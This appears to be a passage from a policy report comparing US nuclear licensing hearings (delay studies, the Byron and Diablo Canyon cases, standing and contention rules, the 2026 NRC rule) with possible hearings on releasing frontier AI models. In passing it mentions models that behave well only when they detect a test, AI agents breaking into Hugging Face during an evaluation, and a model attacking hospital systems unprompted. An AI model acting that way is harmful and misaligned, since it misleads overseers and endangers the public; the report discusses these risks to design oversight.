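The 24 projects have 47 entries in total, about two causes each. Public participation accounts for six. Most of the others are technical questions that the company and the NRC staff had not resolved, such as whether the emergency cooling system would work.

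The delay caused by public participation is harder to measure. Ehrlich estimates that safety and environmental questions caused about six months of delay on average, as did public participation. The two figures overlap, because an intervenor's objection can prolong the staff's review.

The second figure is also hard to reconcile with the table. If six months is an average across all 24 projects, the six in the table must have been delayed by about two years each, unless informal interventions that the table leaves out delayed many others. If it is an average across only the six affected projects, the public added about six weeks per project across all 24. Ehrlich's summary fits the first reading better, and it covers informal interventions, but he also writes that most delays from hearings and interventions were short. The study is good evidence that outsiders caused some delay, but its figures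 are a poor guide to how much.

Ehrlich acknowledged that several things often hold up a project at once, so removing one of them may save no time. At Catawba in South Carolina, the utility postponed two reactors because it was short of money, but the NRC's review of the emergency cooling system would have delayed them anyway. At Waterford in Louisiana, the NRC contended that the utility had let the safety review drag on because it was waiting for the outcome of a competition dispute, though the dates alone would suggest that the review itself caused the delay.

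Outsiders also affected the schedule in ways that the table would not list as public participation. In 1971 a citizens' group, the Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Committee, won a court ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission must weigh the costs and benefits of every proposed plant against alternatives. The average construction permit review grew from 21 months in 1971 to 35 months in 1972. Reactors were also getting bigger and more complex, so the ruling does not explain the whole increase, but some of the environmental delays in the table probably resulted from it.

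#### Delays after construction began

The longest delays came later. Ehrlich found that 84 reactors under construction in August 1977 were running an average of 26 months late, for a total of 2,189 months. Utilities' lowered forecasts of electricity demand caused 27% of the delay, the largest share, and trouble raising money caused another 19%. The NRC's actions caused at most 173 months, about 8% of the total.

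By Ehrlich's figures, permit reviews took about three years, and reactors then due for completion within a few years would take about seven and a half years to build. Most of the slippage during construction had commercial causes. These findings do not support the account given by the Heritage Foundation, which supported the industry. Its briefing on the Carter bill, *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)*, put the time needed to build a plant at 12 to 15 years and attributed the overwhelming majority of it to regulation. The briefing also reported critics' complaints about intervenors' delaying tactics.

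The construction figures largely exclude disputes over operating licences, though, which can leave a finished plant idle. The average reactor in the sample was only 27% complete, so most had not reached the operating licence hearing. The study also came out in March 1979, the month of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after which the NRC imposed many new requirements, so it offers little evidence about the long licensing fights of the 1980s.

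Ehrlich expected the bill's changes to public participation to save no more than a few months per reactor. Standard designs, which would let the NRC settle most technical questions once and reuse the answers, could cut 12 to 18 months from the safety review if the agency applied them rigorously. This is the part of the study most relevant to AI, because the NRC of the 1970s was still working out its standards for emergency cooling, and an AI regulator would start with far less agreement about how to test a model. The regulator's own uncertainty would probably delay decisions more than challengers would, at least in the early years. The study's figures for months and dollars do not apply to AI, since an AI developer does not face a seven-year building programme or a collapse in demand for electricity.

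### How long recent hearings took

The evidence on recent hearings comes mainly from the NRC and is less detailed than Ehrlich's. The agency's old model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, from its triggering event to the board's decision. The NRC wrote in the final rule, quoted by Gayed, that the average has been substantially longer. Newsroom America, relaying the agency's announcement, reports that hearings often took years. The two statements are compatible because the evidentiary phase is only the last part of a contested hearing.

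*Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal that preceded the rule, explained that evidentiary hearings generally began only after the agency's staff had finished their review. Much of the time a hearing took was therefore likely to delay the licensing decision.

The NRC runs these hearings and should know how long they last, but it made these statements to justify a rule, ordered by the president, that sets much tighter deadlines. With perhaps three to five evidentiary hearings a year, one or two very long cases could also raise the average greatly. The median and the individual dates would be needed to tell how long a typical case takes.

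A long hearing also does not necessarily delay a plant, because the company may not be ready to build. The hearing may have run long because the company changed its design partway through, and the NRC acknowledges that intervenors often file new contentions because an applicant has amended its application. An appeal does not in itself add delay, because a board's decision normally takes effect immediately.

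The NRC did identify in its proposal one way an intervenor could cause delay with little effort. In certain proceedings, a new contention could hold up a licence before the board had decided whether there was a good reason for filing it late. The NRC proposed that a late contention should not count as pending until the board had found a good reason for the late filing. This small procedural change would remove an opportunity for delay without stopping anyone from making a serious objection on time.

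The same choice would arise with AI. If a developer may release a model while an objection is pending, a year-long hearing would cause little delay but could not prevent harm during that year. If the developer has to wait, the hearing would delay the release by a year. The length of reactor hearings is therefore a poor guide to how much delay AI hearings would cause.

### Whether hearings made plants safer

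Safety is harder to measure than delay, which can be counted in months. Most of the evidence on safety comes from hearing participants and individual cases.

In 1974 the political scientist Steven Ebbin and the physicist Raphael Kasper, of George Washington University, published a book on citizen groups in reactor licensing. According to Duffey's review, *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, they interviewed more than 100 people involved in regulating plants, spent 48 days at hearings and drew on more than 200 written sources. The National Science Foundation paid for the work. Duffey also points out that most members of the project's advisory committee had environmental connections.

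Ebbin and Kasper criticized the hearings on grounds similar to Green's. Their method suits that kind of conclusion, because someone who sits through 48 days of hearings can see whether citizens get the documents in time, whether the board takes their witnesses seriously and whether anyone seems open to changing their mind. Interviews cannot establish how much safer a plant became, because the participants may not know. An intervenor will tend to credit the intervention for a design change, and the company's engineers may say they would have made it anyway.

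Ebbin and Kasper's study is more useful for designing an AI hearing than for deciding whether to have one. Many of the practical problems they could observe, such as citizens facing better-informed opponents, do not depend on reactor technology. A researcher could repeat the study at the first AI hearings and learn a lot within a year.

#### Byron

In January 1984 a licensing board refused to authorise an operating licence for the Byron plant in northern Illinois, which Commonwealth Edison had almost finished building. Local groups, including the League of Women Voters of Rockford, had challenged the plant's quality assurance, the system of inspections and records meant to show that contractors built it as designed. The board had lost confidence in that system, particularly in the work of the electrical contractor, Hatfield Electric.

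The company was already reinspecting the work, because NRC inspectors had raised doubts about the qualifications of the contractors' own inspectors. The NRC staff were willing to oversee the rest of the reinspection after the hearing closed, but the licensing board would not leave it to them. In May an appeal board sent the case back so that the licensing board could hear the results. After more testimony, the licensing board approved the licence that October.

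Byron shows that boards do not always side with the company and the staff. Both told the board that the problem was under control, and the board demanded proof. The hearing also held up the plant's licence, although it may have delayed the opening by less than the nine months between the two rulings if Commonwealth Edison still had work to finish.

The safety benefit is much less clear. NRC inspectors had found part of the problem, so the intervenors did not discover it on their own, and the reinspection satisfied the board that the plant was sound. A critic can reasonably say that the refusal delayed a safe plant. A supporter can reply that nobody had good grounds for calling it safe until the reinspection was complete. They disagree about whether gaining well-founded confidence justifies the delay when the plant turns out to be safe.

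The same argument would arise over AI. Suppose a board blocked a release because the developer had rushed its safety tests, and more careful tests then found nothing wrong. The developer would call the delay a waste. But a regulator that accepted rushed tests whenever their results were reassuring would sooner or later approve a dangerous model.

#### Diablo Canyon

Intervenors at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, spent years arguing about earthquakes because geologists had identified a fault a few miles offshore after construction began. A licensing board and then an appeal board accepted Pacific Gas and Electric's case that the plant could withstand a large earthquake on the fault. In September 1981 the NRC gave the company a licence to load fuel and run the first reactor at low power.

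Within days, one of the company's own engineers noticed that designers had used the wrong diagram to work out the earthquake loads on some of Unit 1's equipment. The diagram showed the plant's other reactor, Unit 2, whose layout is a mirror image of Unit 1's. The NRC suspended the licence that November. Outside reviewers then found more design errors, and the plant did not get permission to run at full power until 1984.

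The hearing missed the mistake even though it covered earthquake safety. The experts on both sides were arguing about how strongly the ground might shake and how the buildings would respond. They had little reason to ask whether each calculation used the correct drawing, and an intervenor would have needed the company's working papers to find out. An appeal board later reopened the case to examine how the company had checked its designs, so intervenors could pursue the failure after somebody else had exposed it.

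The timing of hearings made such errors even harder to catch. Ehrlich notes that companies had completed only 30 to 35% of a reactor's design when the NRC reviewed the application for a construction permit. They did the rest during construction. A hearing at that stage could test the general plan but not the detailed calculations, many of which did not exist yet.

AI has close equivalents to both problems. A developer could test one version of a model and release another, or run its tests with a safeguard that some customers can switch off. An outside expert reading the safety case might never suspect either, but an evaluator working inside the company could check. A hearing held before training starts would have to judge a plan, because the finished model's abilities would still be unknown. The error missed at Diablo Canyon is a good reason not to rely on hearings alone, though one case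 is not enough to estimate how often hearings fail or succeed.

### Fixes that leave no ruling

In the earlier example, a town worries about flooding at a proposed reactor. Its hydrologist finds a mistake in the company's study, and the town files a contention. The company agrees to build a higher flood wall, and the town withdraws. The plant is safer, but no board has ruled, so a researcher who counted only rulings in favour of intervenors would miss the case.

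The company might also build the higher wall before it applies, because its lawyers expect the town to object. Researchers would then have no petition to find. This deterrent effect could be close to zero, or it could be the most valuable thing hearings do, much as the prospect of an audit improves the accounts of companies that are never audited.

Ehrlich wrote that interventions were often resolved informally, and that this led people to underestimate both the delay and the safety benefit. He also credited many interventions with drawing attention to important safety and environmental issues, but did not count them.

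Even when a change is visible, it can be hard to tell who caused it. The NRC staff typically asked an applicant several hundred questions over two rounds. If a flood wall was made taller after the town's petition, the reason may have been the petition, one of the staff's questions, or a mistake the company's engineers found themselves.

Hidden effects can be harmful too. A company that fears a hearing might spend months on studies that protect it in litigation but do nothing for safety. Defenders of hearings who cite problems that companies quietly fixed should also accept abandoned projects as evidence against hearings.

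Comparing contested plants with uncontested ones would not reliably show whether hearings improved safety. Intervenors may well choose plants with more problems, which would make hearings look useless or even harmful. Serious accidents are too rare for a comparison of accident rates to mean much. Minor faults are common enough to count, but counting them would miss improvements such as a better evacuation plan.

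The comparison would also miss any effect on the NRC's general standards. Cohen (1979), a Caltech thesis, described a common complaint among supporters of nuclear power that uninformed public criticism had pushed the NRC into needlessly strict rules. If public pressure did change the rules, it changed them for uncontested plants too. Whether that was a benefit or a drawback of participation depends on whether the stricter rules were justified, which the two sides disputed.

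#### Measuring the effect in AI

Some objections would be easier to check with AI than with reactors, because a developer can keep a copy of a model and test it again, while nobody can rebuild a reactor to find out whether an intervenor was right. If a challenger claimed that the developer gave up too soon when trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model, independent testers could later spend ten times as long on the stored copy to see whether they succeed. If they did this both for objections that the board rejected and for those that the parties settled, the regulator would gradually learn which kinds of objection tend to be right.

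To make that possible, the regulator would have to require developers to keep the original model, the safeguards around it and the test records. It could also require every settlement to list what the developer had changed. The NRC's experience suggests starting these records with the first case, since researchers can't easily reconstruct the reasons for a change years later.

Retesting would work best for claims about what a model can do. It would work less well for claims that thousands of copies might behave dangerously together after release, or that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Deterrence would remain hard to measure because developers would also change their safety practices for many other reasons.

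A regulator could get better evidence by commissioning outside risk cases for randomly selected models, without taking away anyone's right to challenge the others. If reviewers found more serious faults in the selected models than in the rest, the difference would probably be due to the extra scrutiny and not to the challengers' choice of targets. Because there are only a few frontier developers, collecting enough cases might take several years. To measure deterrence as well, the regulator could tell some developers in advance that their next model would face a risk case, then compare their safety cases with those of developers it had not warned.

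## Who would be allowed to challenge

A reactor threatens the people who live near it more than anyone else, and the NRC uses that difference to decide who may contest a licence. AI models have no such neighbours, so a law that copied the NRC's rules on standing word for word could create a right to a hearing that hardly anyone could use.

### The NRC's test

The Atomic Energy Act gives a hearing to people with an affected interest but does not define the term. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined it in 1976, in a case about the proposed Pebble Springs reactors in Oregon. According to the NRC's history of its rules, the Commission chose to apply the test that federal courts use, although it did not have to. It thought its proceedings benefited from opponents who had something real to lose.

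A petitioner must show an injury. The injury can be in the future, but it must be likely and affect the petitioner in a distinct way. The petitioner must also be able to trace it to the licence (causation), and a favourable decision must be likely to prevent or repair it (redress). The injury must also fall within the "zone of interests", meaning the kinds of interest that the relevant statute protects. Someone who dislikes the look of cooling towers has an injury, but it would not count under a law concerned only with safety.

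The NRC does not require most reactor petitioners to show injury. It presumes that people who live within 50 miles of a plant, or are often in that area, have standing in proceedings to build a reactor, run it or renew its licence. Companies planning new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and Fermi in Michigan challenged this presumption, arguing that a serious accident was so improbable that the neighbours' injury was only hypothetical.

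The Commission rejected the argument in both cases in 2009. The presumption depends on who would be in danger if a reactor released radioactive material, not on how likely a release is. The Calvert Cliffs licensing board also reasoned that when petitions are due, the only available estimate of the accident risk is the company's own, which a petitioner may want to dispute.

About 17 million people lived within 50 miles of the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, in 2010. Yet judging by the NRC's forecasts, generous standing has not led to a large number of challenges, partly because cases are expensive and the rules on contentions are strict.

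An organisation can qualify through its members. It must identify at least one member who would have standing individually and has authorised it to act, and the case must relate to the organisation's purpose. A national group can therefore contest a plant anywhere in the country if it has a willing member nearby.

eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* (2026), the online edition of the NRC's hearing regulations, exempts a state, local government or federally recognised tribe from demonstrating standing if the reactor is inside its boundaries. A neighbouring state must still demonstrate standing. All of these governments need an admissible contention, and each must appoint a single representative.

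Standing affects who may join a hearing more than what they may argue there. In 2009 the Commission ruled that a petitioner with standing may raise any admissible contention that could lead it to refuse the licence, even one unrelated to the petitioner's own injury. A farmer who qualifies by living near the plant could therefore point out a flaw that mainly endangers its workers.

### Admission at the board's discretion

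In the Pebble Springs case, the Commission also allowed boards to admit people who lacked standing but had something to contribute. A board had to weigh six factors. Those in favor of admission were how much the petitioner would help build a sound record, what interest the petitioner had, and how the decision might affect that interest. Those against were whether the interest could be protected by other means, whether an existing party already represented it, and how much the petitioner would widen or delay the case.

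Lawyers call this discretionary intervention, and the NRC's staff disliked it early on. In 1981 James Tourtellotte, one of the agency's senior hearing lawyers, complained that boards granted it too freely and did not explain their reasons. He wanted to abolish it, and the NRC considered doing so in the 1980s but kept it.

In 2004 the Commission wrote discretionary intervention into its regulations and called it an extraordinary procedure. It added that a board could consider such a request only if another petitioner had already established standing and had a contention admitted. Four years later, in a case about the Palisades plant in Michigan and other reactors, the Commission turned down a request because no petitioner had standing.

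In March 2026 the NRC proposed to end the practice, arguing that boards rarely granted it, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). That reason is weak, because the NRC's own condition probably helped make grants rare, and a power that boards hardly ever use cannot cause much delay.

It is not clear whether the final rule includes the proposal. The agency's announcement, as relayed by Newsroom America, explains the new schedules but does not mention discretionary intervention. Neither does a short account on *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis's blog, which dates the rule to November. The rule applies only to hearing opportunities that open after it takes effect, so boards can still use the old provision in earlier cases.

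### What losing party status costs

*NRC v. Texas*, a 2025 Supreme Court case over a storage site for spent nuclear fuel, shows that access to the courts can depend on being admitted as a party to the licensing proceeding. The Hobbs Act lets a "party aggrieved" by certain agency orders challenge them in a federal appeals court. Neither Texas nor Fasken, an oil and land company, had become a party, so neither could challenge the license under the Act.

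A lower court had heard their case anyway, under an exception for agencies that act wholly outside their powers, and had cancelled the licence. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the exception does not apply to people who had another way to get into court. Texas could have tried to intervene, and Fasken had already brought a separate case against the NRC's refusal to admit it and lost. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that Texas and Fasken had taken part in the proceeding and that an agency should not be able to escape review through its own rules on who counts as a party.

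The Court never decided Texas's main argument, that the NRC had no power to license a private waste store away from a reactor. Challenging the refusal of a hearing is also much narrower than challenging a licence. If the environmental groups had won *Beyond Nuclear v NRC*, a 2024 case over another waste store (Rao, 2024), they would have gained a hearing, but the win would not have cancelled the licence.

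Copying this arrangement for AI would favour the developer. As the applicant, a developer would always be a party and could go to court if the regulator refused a release. If no outsider could meet the test for standing, nobody could challenge an approval in court.

### Why distance fails for AI

A developer may run copies of the same model in data centres in several countries, for customers in many more. People who live beside one of those data centres have a distinct interest in it, mostly because of its noise, water use and electricity demand, but they are no more likely than anyone else to suffer if the model helps a terrorist.

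The reasoning behind the 50-mile presumption also applies to AI. The NRC asks who would face a realistic threat if the worst happened, however unlikely that is. If an AI model could help to start a pandemic, everyone would face that threat. The presumption works for reactors because it includes millions of people but still excludes most of the country.

#### A resident and an advocacy group

Suppose Congress requires a licence to release a frontier model and copies the NRC's test for standing. A developer applies, and in its safety case it accepts that the model has enough biological knowledge to help someone make a dangerous virus but argues that safeguards will stop it from doing so. A schoolteacher in Ohio and a national biosecurity campaign group with 20,000 members both think the safeguards are too easy to get around.

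If the teacher is right, she could catch the virus and die, which would be an injury, but everybody else faces the same risk. In a 1992 case about a waste site in Utah, a licensing board held that a "generalized grievance", which all citizens or a large class of them share about equally, does not give anyone standing. Its examples included a broad public interest in regulation and the economic interest of electricity customers. The teacher could argue that a risk of death is different from those interests.

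She could also cite *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to sue over climate change even though the whole world shares the harm. But Massachusetts could point to the loss of its own coastline to the sea, and the Court gave weight to its position as a state. The teacher has neither advantage. She would also have to show, without a presumption in her favor, that the injury was likely. The most detailed estimate of that risk would come from the developer.

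Causation would be even harder to show. Before the virus could harm her, somebody would have to decide to make it, get past the safeguards, succeed in producing it in a laboratory and release it. Courts are reluctant to trace an injury to a defendant when the injury depends on other people's independent choices, unless those choices are predictable. The causal chain would be shorter if she feared that the model might attack a hospital's computers without anyone telling it to.

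To show redress, the teacher would have to argue that refusing the licence would make her safer. That is plausible if no other available model can give the same help, but stopping the release may achieve little if a rival has already released one that can. Redress would therefore be easiest to show for the first model with a new dangerous ability, which is probably the most important one to examine. Developers of later models could use their rivals' releases as a defence.

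She would easily satisfy the zone-of-interests requirement, since a law meant to prevent AI catastrophes protects her interest in staying alive.

The group needs a member with standing, and having 20,000 members who share the same general risk does not help. It might find one who is unusually exposed, such as the manager of a hospital network that the model could attack. Under the Commission's 2009 ruling, the group might then be able to argue about viruses too, because either objection could block the release. It could not base standing on the money it had spent opposing the model, an argument the Supreme Court rejected for federal court in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

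Discretionary intervention would suit the group better, because its biologists might know things the board needed to hear. But the 2004 condition would keep the group out unless somebody else had already qualified, and nobody may be able to qualify when a danger affects everyone equally.

Congress could avoid this result by giving every adult the right to request a hearing on an AI model. The Constitution's limits on standing bind federal courts, not agencies, and the Commission recognised in the Pebble Springs case that an agency may admit more people than its statute requires. But the constitutional limits would apply if the teacher lost and appealed, so a federal court might be unable to hear her case even though she had taken part in the whole hearing.

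### Who can sue now

Outsiders can already go to court, as two lawsuits filed in November 2026 show. On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

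The main law of this kind, the state's Unfair Competition Law, gives a private plaintiff standing only if they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided that it did not do so for the lawsuit. This is more generous than the federal rule, and it may allow an advocacy group to sue in state court. But the group's right to sue would then depend on how it had used its staff, which has very little to do with whether AI threatens humanity.

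California sued OpenAI four days later. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

A state attorney general can establish standing much more easily, because the Unfair Competition Law lets public officials sue without having lost anything. California can also point to something that has already happened, whereas Public Citizen and its allies are asking a court to act on a mostly future danger. Neither lawsuit is a substitute for a licensing hearing, because neither would have a judge decide, before a release, whether one model's safety case is good enough. The nonprofits object to a whole category of research,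 and California is suing over an incident.

### Who could act for everyone else

Distance is not a useful test for who should be allowed to challenge AI safety decisions, so a law could base eligibility on what challengers know or whom they represent. The EU's AI Act does this in a limited way. Article 89 lets downstream providers, the companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products, complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. They must describe the facts and explain which provisions they think the provider has infringed.

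These companies work with the model every day and may notice faults that its testers missed. But their products depend on the model, so they will suffer if a regulator withdraws it, and they may not want to anger their supplier. They seem more likely to complain about missing documentation than about a catastrophic risk. Ordinary users have less to lose by complaining, and there are far more of them, but most cannot try a model until its developer releases it.

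Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's systemic-risk category. The experts do not have to show that they have been harmed, which removes the problem of standing. The European Commission may then investigate but does not have to, and the experts do not become parties to a case. The Commission also selects the panel, so a critic who distrusts the regulator may distrust the panel too.

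A developer's employees know the most about its work. At Diablo Canyon, one of the company's own engineers found the error that years of hearings had missed. California's SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for these reports. But few people would want to go further and oppose their employer at a public hearing, so employees would probably be more useful as witnesses or confidential sources for someone else's challenge.

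State attorneys general have lawyers, investigators and a duty to the public. Under the NRC's rule for governments, a state qualifies automatically if the reactor is within its boundaries. People in every state would use a major AI model, so all 50 attorneys general could claim to qualify in the same way. An AI regulator could require states that raise the same objection to appoint one representative, as the NRC does when several petitioners sponsor a contention together. Attorneys general are politicians, and one whose state depends on AI companies for jobs and taxes may not want to object.

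Advocacy groups have fewer divided loyalties. EU environmental law already lets some of them act over harm that affects no one in particular. Under the Aarhus Regulation, a nonprofit can ask an EU institution to review its own decision if the group is independent, works mainly on environmental protection and has existed for more than two years. Since 2023, other members of the public have been able to do the same if they show that the decision affects their rights more directly than it affects the public at large. Otherwise, they must show a sufficient public interest and gather 4,000 supporters from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each.

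An AI law could combine these methods by accrediting expert groups in advance and letting others qualify with enough signatures. But a two-year minimum would exclude many groups in this young field, and signatures show how popular an objection is, not whether it is correct. Even so, accredited groups and state attorneys general look like the best candidates for challenging a catastrophic risk. They have reasons to act before anyone is hurt, and a statute could admit them without requiring them to show a distinct injury.

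If AI hearings also followed the Commission's 2009 ruling on what intervenors may argue, a few such challengers could raise objections on behalf of everyone. The teacher in Ohio would not need to be admitted herself if she could persuade one of them that she was right. But she would depend on their priorities, and they might all decline to raise an unpopular or very technical objection.

### Competitors and delay

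A broader right to challenge will lead more people to use it for reasons other than safety, such as delaying a rival's release. The zone-of-interests requirement blocks the most obvious challenges of this kind. In the late 1990s Envirocare of Utah, a waste disposal company, asked for hearings on licence changes that let two other companies compete with it, complaining that the NRC was holding them to lower standards. The Commission refused because the Atomic Energy Act does not protect a company's market position, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1999.

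A competitor can still be right about safety, and engineers at rival AI companies are among the few people who could recognise a badly designed test. A regulator could accept their evidence without making their employers parties to the case, so those companies would not have the power to prolong it. A rival might then pay an advocacy group to object on its behalf, so accredited groups should have to disclose their funders.

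The NRC's regulations, as published in the eCFR, also treat a signature on a filing as a declaration that its purpose is not delay. The agency may strike a document signed with intent to defeat this rule. Motives are hard to prove, so the rule probably stops only the most obvious attempts at delay.

Early screening is more promising. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the NRC's March 2026 proposal would separate rulings on standing from rulings on contentions to save effort. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* on the proposal supported keeping the public's opportunity to raise concerns, but asked for strict, consistent tests of standing and admissibility for contentions filed after the record closes.

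A separate ruling on standing would save time in AI cases only if the test were simple. A board could check a group's accreditation in an afternoon, but it might need months to decide whether a virus threatens one schoolteacher more than her neighbours, and it would learn nothing from this about whether the model's safeguards work.

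## What a challenger would have to show

To get a hearing on a reactor, a neighbour needs both standing and an admissible contention. Most neighbours can establish standing easily, so the contention requirement does more to determine which safety questions a licensing board hears.

### The six requirements

Section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's regulations, as published in the eCFR, sets six requirements for a contention in an ordinary licensing case. A board can reject a contention that fails any one of them. The town from the earlier example, downstream of a proposed reactor, would have to meet all six to contend that the company's flood study is too optimistic.

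The town must state a specific issue of law or fact. "The plant could flood" is too vague, because the company would not know what to answer. "The study underestimates the highest flood because it ignores the dam upstream" is specific enough that everyone would address the same question.

It must also briefly explain the basis for the objection, which here might be that the dam is old and its collapse would send more water past the site than any storm in the study. This explanation also limits the dispute. A town that gets into the case by arguing about a dam cannot raise a new argument about hurricanes at the hearing.

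The issue must be within the scope of the proceeding, which the Commission sets in its hearing notice. A board has authority over one application, so it cannot decide whether Congress should subsidise nuclear power or whether the company's other plants are safe.

The issue must be material to a finding that the NRC has to make before it grants the licence. If the reactor would stand 20 metres above the worst flood that the town's own hydrologist predicts, a two-metre error in the study would not affect the decision. This requirement avoids hearings that could not change the result.

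The town must then set out the facts or expert opinions that support its position and cite its sources. It does not have to prove its case yet. When the Commission introduced this requirement, it explained that a single fact or opinion might be enough. But an expert's conclusion isn't enough without reasons, so the hydrologist has to give them. The requirement is meant to keep out people who hope to find a case during the hearing.

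Finally, the town must show that it has a genuine dispute with the company. It has to identify the parts of the application it disputes and explain why. If it thinks something is missing, it must say what it is and why the law requires it. The town therefore has to read the application closely. If the company dealt with the dam in an appendix, the town has to say what is wrong with the appendix.

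### Why the NRC tightened the test

Until 1989, a petitioner had to explain the basis for a contention but did not have to support it with evidence. In a case about the proposed Allens Creek plant in Texas, a petitioner argued that a marine farm growing plants for fuel would do less environmental harm than the reactor. An appeal board ruled in 1980 that the petitioner could raise the argument without supporting it first, because its truth was a question for later.

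In a 1999 decision on the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the Commission described what it disliked about the old rule. Boards had held hearings on contentions that rested on little more than speculation. Some intervenors copied their contentions from cases about other reactors. Others, who knew little about nuclear power and had no evidence of their own, tried to build a case by cross-examining the company's witnesses. Congress had also urged the agency to limit hearings to genuine and substantive issues.

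The 1989 rule therefore also required challengers to provide supporting evidence and show a genuine dispute over specific parts of the application. This was a reasonable response to the copied contentions, but it also shut out people who correctly suspected a problem but couldn't prove it because the evidence was in the company's files. The engineer who found the wrong diagram at Diablo Canyon had access to the company's working papers. A neighbour who only suspected that someone had mixed up the drawings would have failed the new test.

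#### The courts' response

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. It pointed out that petitioners had to file before the NRC staff published their safety and environmental reviews. If those reviews revealed a new problem, the NRC's restrictions on late contentions might prevent anyone from getting a hearing on it.

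The court upheld the rule in 1990, holding that the Atomic Energy Act does not give people an automatic right to a hearing and that the NRC may first require a specific, supported objection. It left open the possibility of a later challenge if the NRC used the rule to exclude a material issue that nobody could have raised in time.

The same court had already set a limit in 1984, in another case that the group brought. The NRC wanted to consider the results of emergency drills in licensing decisions but keep those results out of the hearing. The court ruled that the agency could not remove a material issue from the hearing altogether. Under the two decisions, the NRC can decide how much support an objection needs, but it cannot rely on evidence that nobody may challenge. An AI law could adopt the same principle, so that a qualified challenger could dispute a developer's test results if a regulator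 relied on them to approve a model.

An AI regulator could not count on the courts being as favourable. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' general practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. If Congress wanted a strict test for AI contentions, it would be safer to write the test into the law than to create only a right to a hearing and let the agency add conditions.

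#### A strict test for a simpler hearing

The NRC moved the contention rule to its present place in 2004, when it rewrote its hearing procedures. It explained in the Federal Register's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) that trial-like procedures had too often led to long and costly cases, and that most cases could produce an adequate record without them. The rewrite made hearings less formal but kept the strict test for getting a hearing.

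A strict test is easiest to justify when hearings are slow and expensive, because admitting a bad contention wastes a lot of time and money. An AI regulator that held brief hearings, mostly in writing, would have less reason to be strict and could admit some objections that the NRC would reject.

### Standing but no hearing at Susquehanna

In September 2006, PPL Susquehanna applied to run its two reactors in Pennsylvania for an extra 20 years. Eric Joseph Epstein, who had no lawyer, petitioned to intervene on 2 January 2007, the last day allowed.

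The company and the NRC staff both argued that Epstein lacked standing. He lived about 56 miles from the plant, just outside the 50-mile zone. But according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2007), he had travelled into the zone for work four to six times a week for eight years. The board decided that this was enough to give him standing. It refused standing to the group Three Mile Island Alert, partly because Epstein had not named any members who lived nearby.

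Epstein raised five contentions, about the company's finances, water use, population figures, tax analysis and emergency planning. The board found none admissible. It dismissed the petition and closed the case on 22 March, 79 days after he filed.

The narrow scope of licence renewal makes it hard to write an admissible contention. On safety, the NRC mainly examines how the company will manage ageing equipment and structures. The NRC has settled many environmental questions for all plants at once, and it keeps a list of the ones it must still answer separately for each plant. After a telephone conference, the board let the participants identify any items on this list that they thought applied to Epstein's contentions.

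Challenges to emergency planning faced an even clearer obstacle, because the NRC's regulations let the agency renew a licence without making a new finding about emergency plans. Even proof that a plant's evacuation plan was hopeless would not be material to the renewal decision.

The NRC says a renewal hearing is the wrong place to argue about emergency plans because it supervises them throughout a plant's life. Anyone can ask the agency to take action against an operating plant, but the agency does not have to hold a hearing on the request. An AI regulator would have a good reason to exclude a model's effect on jobs, for example, from a hearing about catastrophic risk, but a much weaker reason to exclude a catastrophic risk that no other proceeding covered.

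Because Epstein was representing himself, the board added a note explaining some of the legal principles. That was considerate, but he needed the help before he filed. An AI regulator could let petitioners check with a neutral adviser whether they had chosen the right proceeding and cited the right documents. This would be cheap and would not require the board to accept weaker evidence.

### The attempt to require more in 2026

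In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed that both sides provide more of their evidence at the start. The law firm Orrick explains that petitioners would have to identify the specific legal requirement at issue and support their contentions more fully. Companies would have to answer the substance of each objection with evidence and expert declarations, as well as arguing about whether the objection was admissible. The NRC expected this to speed up decisions. It also proposed separate rulings on standing.

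The final rule dropped both ideas, according to Gayed. It added 10 to 20 days to several deadlines to compensate, and left the standard for admitting contentions unchanged. The NRC's announcement, as Newsroom America relayed it, mentions neither proposal.

The requirement for more evidence would have applied to both sides but been harder on petitioners. A company has usually worked on its application for years and employs the people who wrote it, while a petitioner may first see the application a few weeks before the deadline.

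Gayed thinks the NRC has imposed a deadline without making it harder to get a hearing. The written test is no harder, but the time allowed also affects who can pass it. The rule, which took effect on 3 December 2026, shortens the period for requesting a hearing from 60 days to 45 for most licence renewals and to 30 for the simplest cases. Epstein used all the time he had. With 45 days, a petitioner in his position would have to find an expert and get a reasoned opinion about two weeks sooner. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* says the shorter deadlines will require more effort earlier in a case.

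The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wanted a strict test for contentions filed after the record closes, one that would exclude anything that "would not significantly improve the license review". An AI regulator should be wary of using such a test at the start of a case, because a board often cannot tell how much an objection will improve a review until it has heard the evidence.

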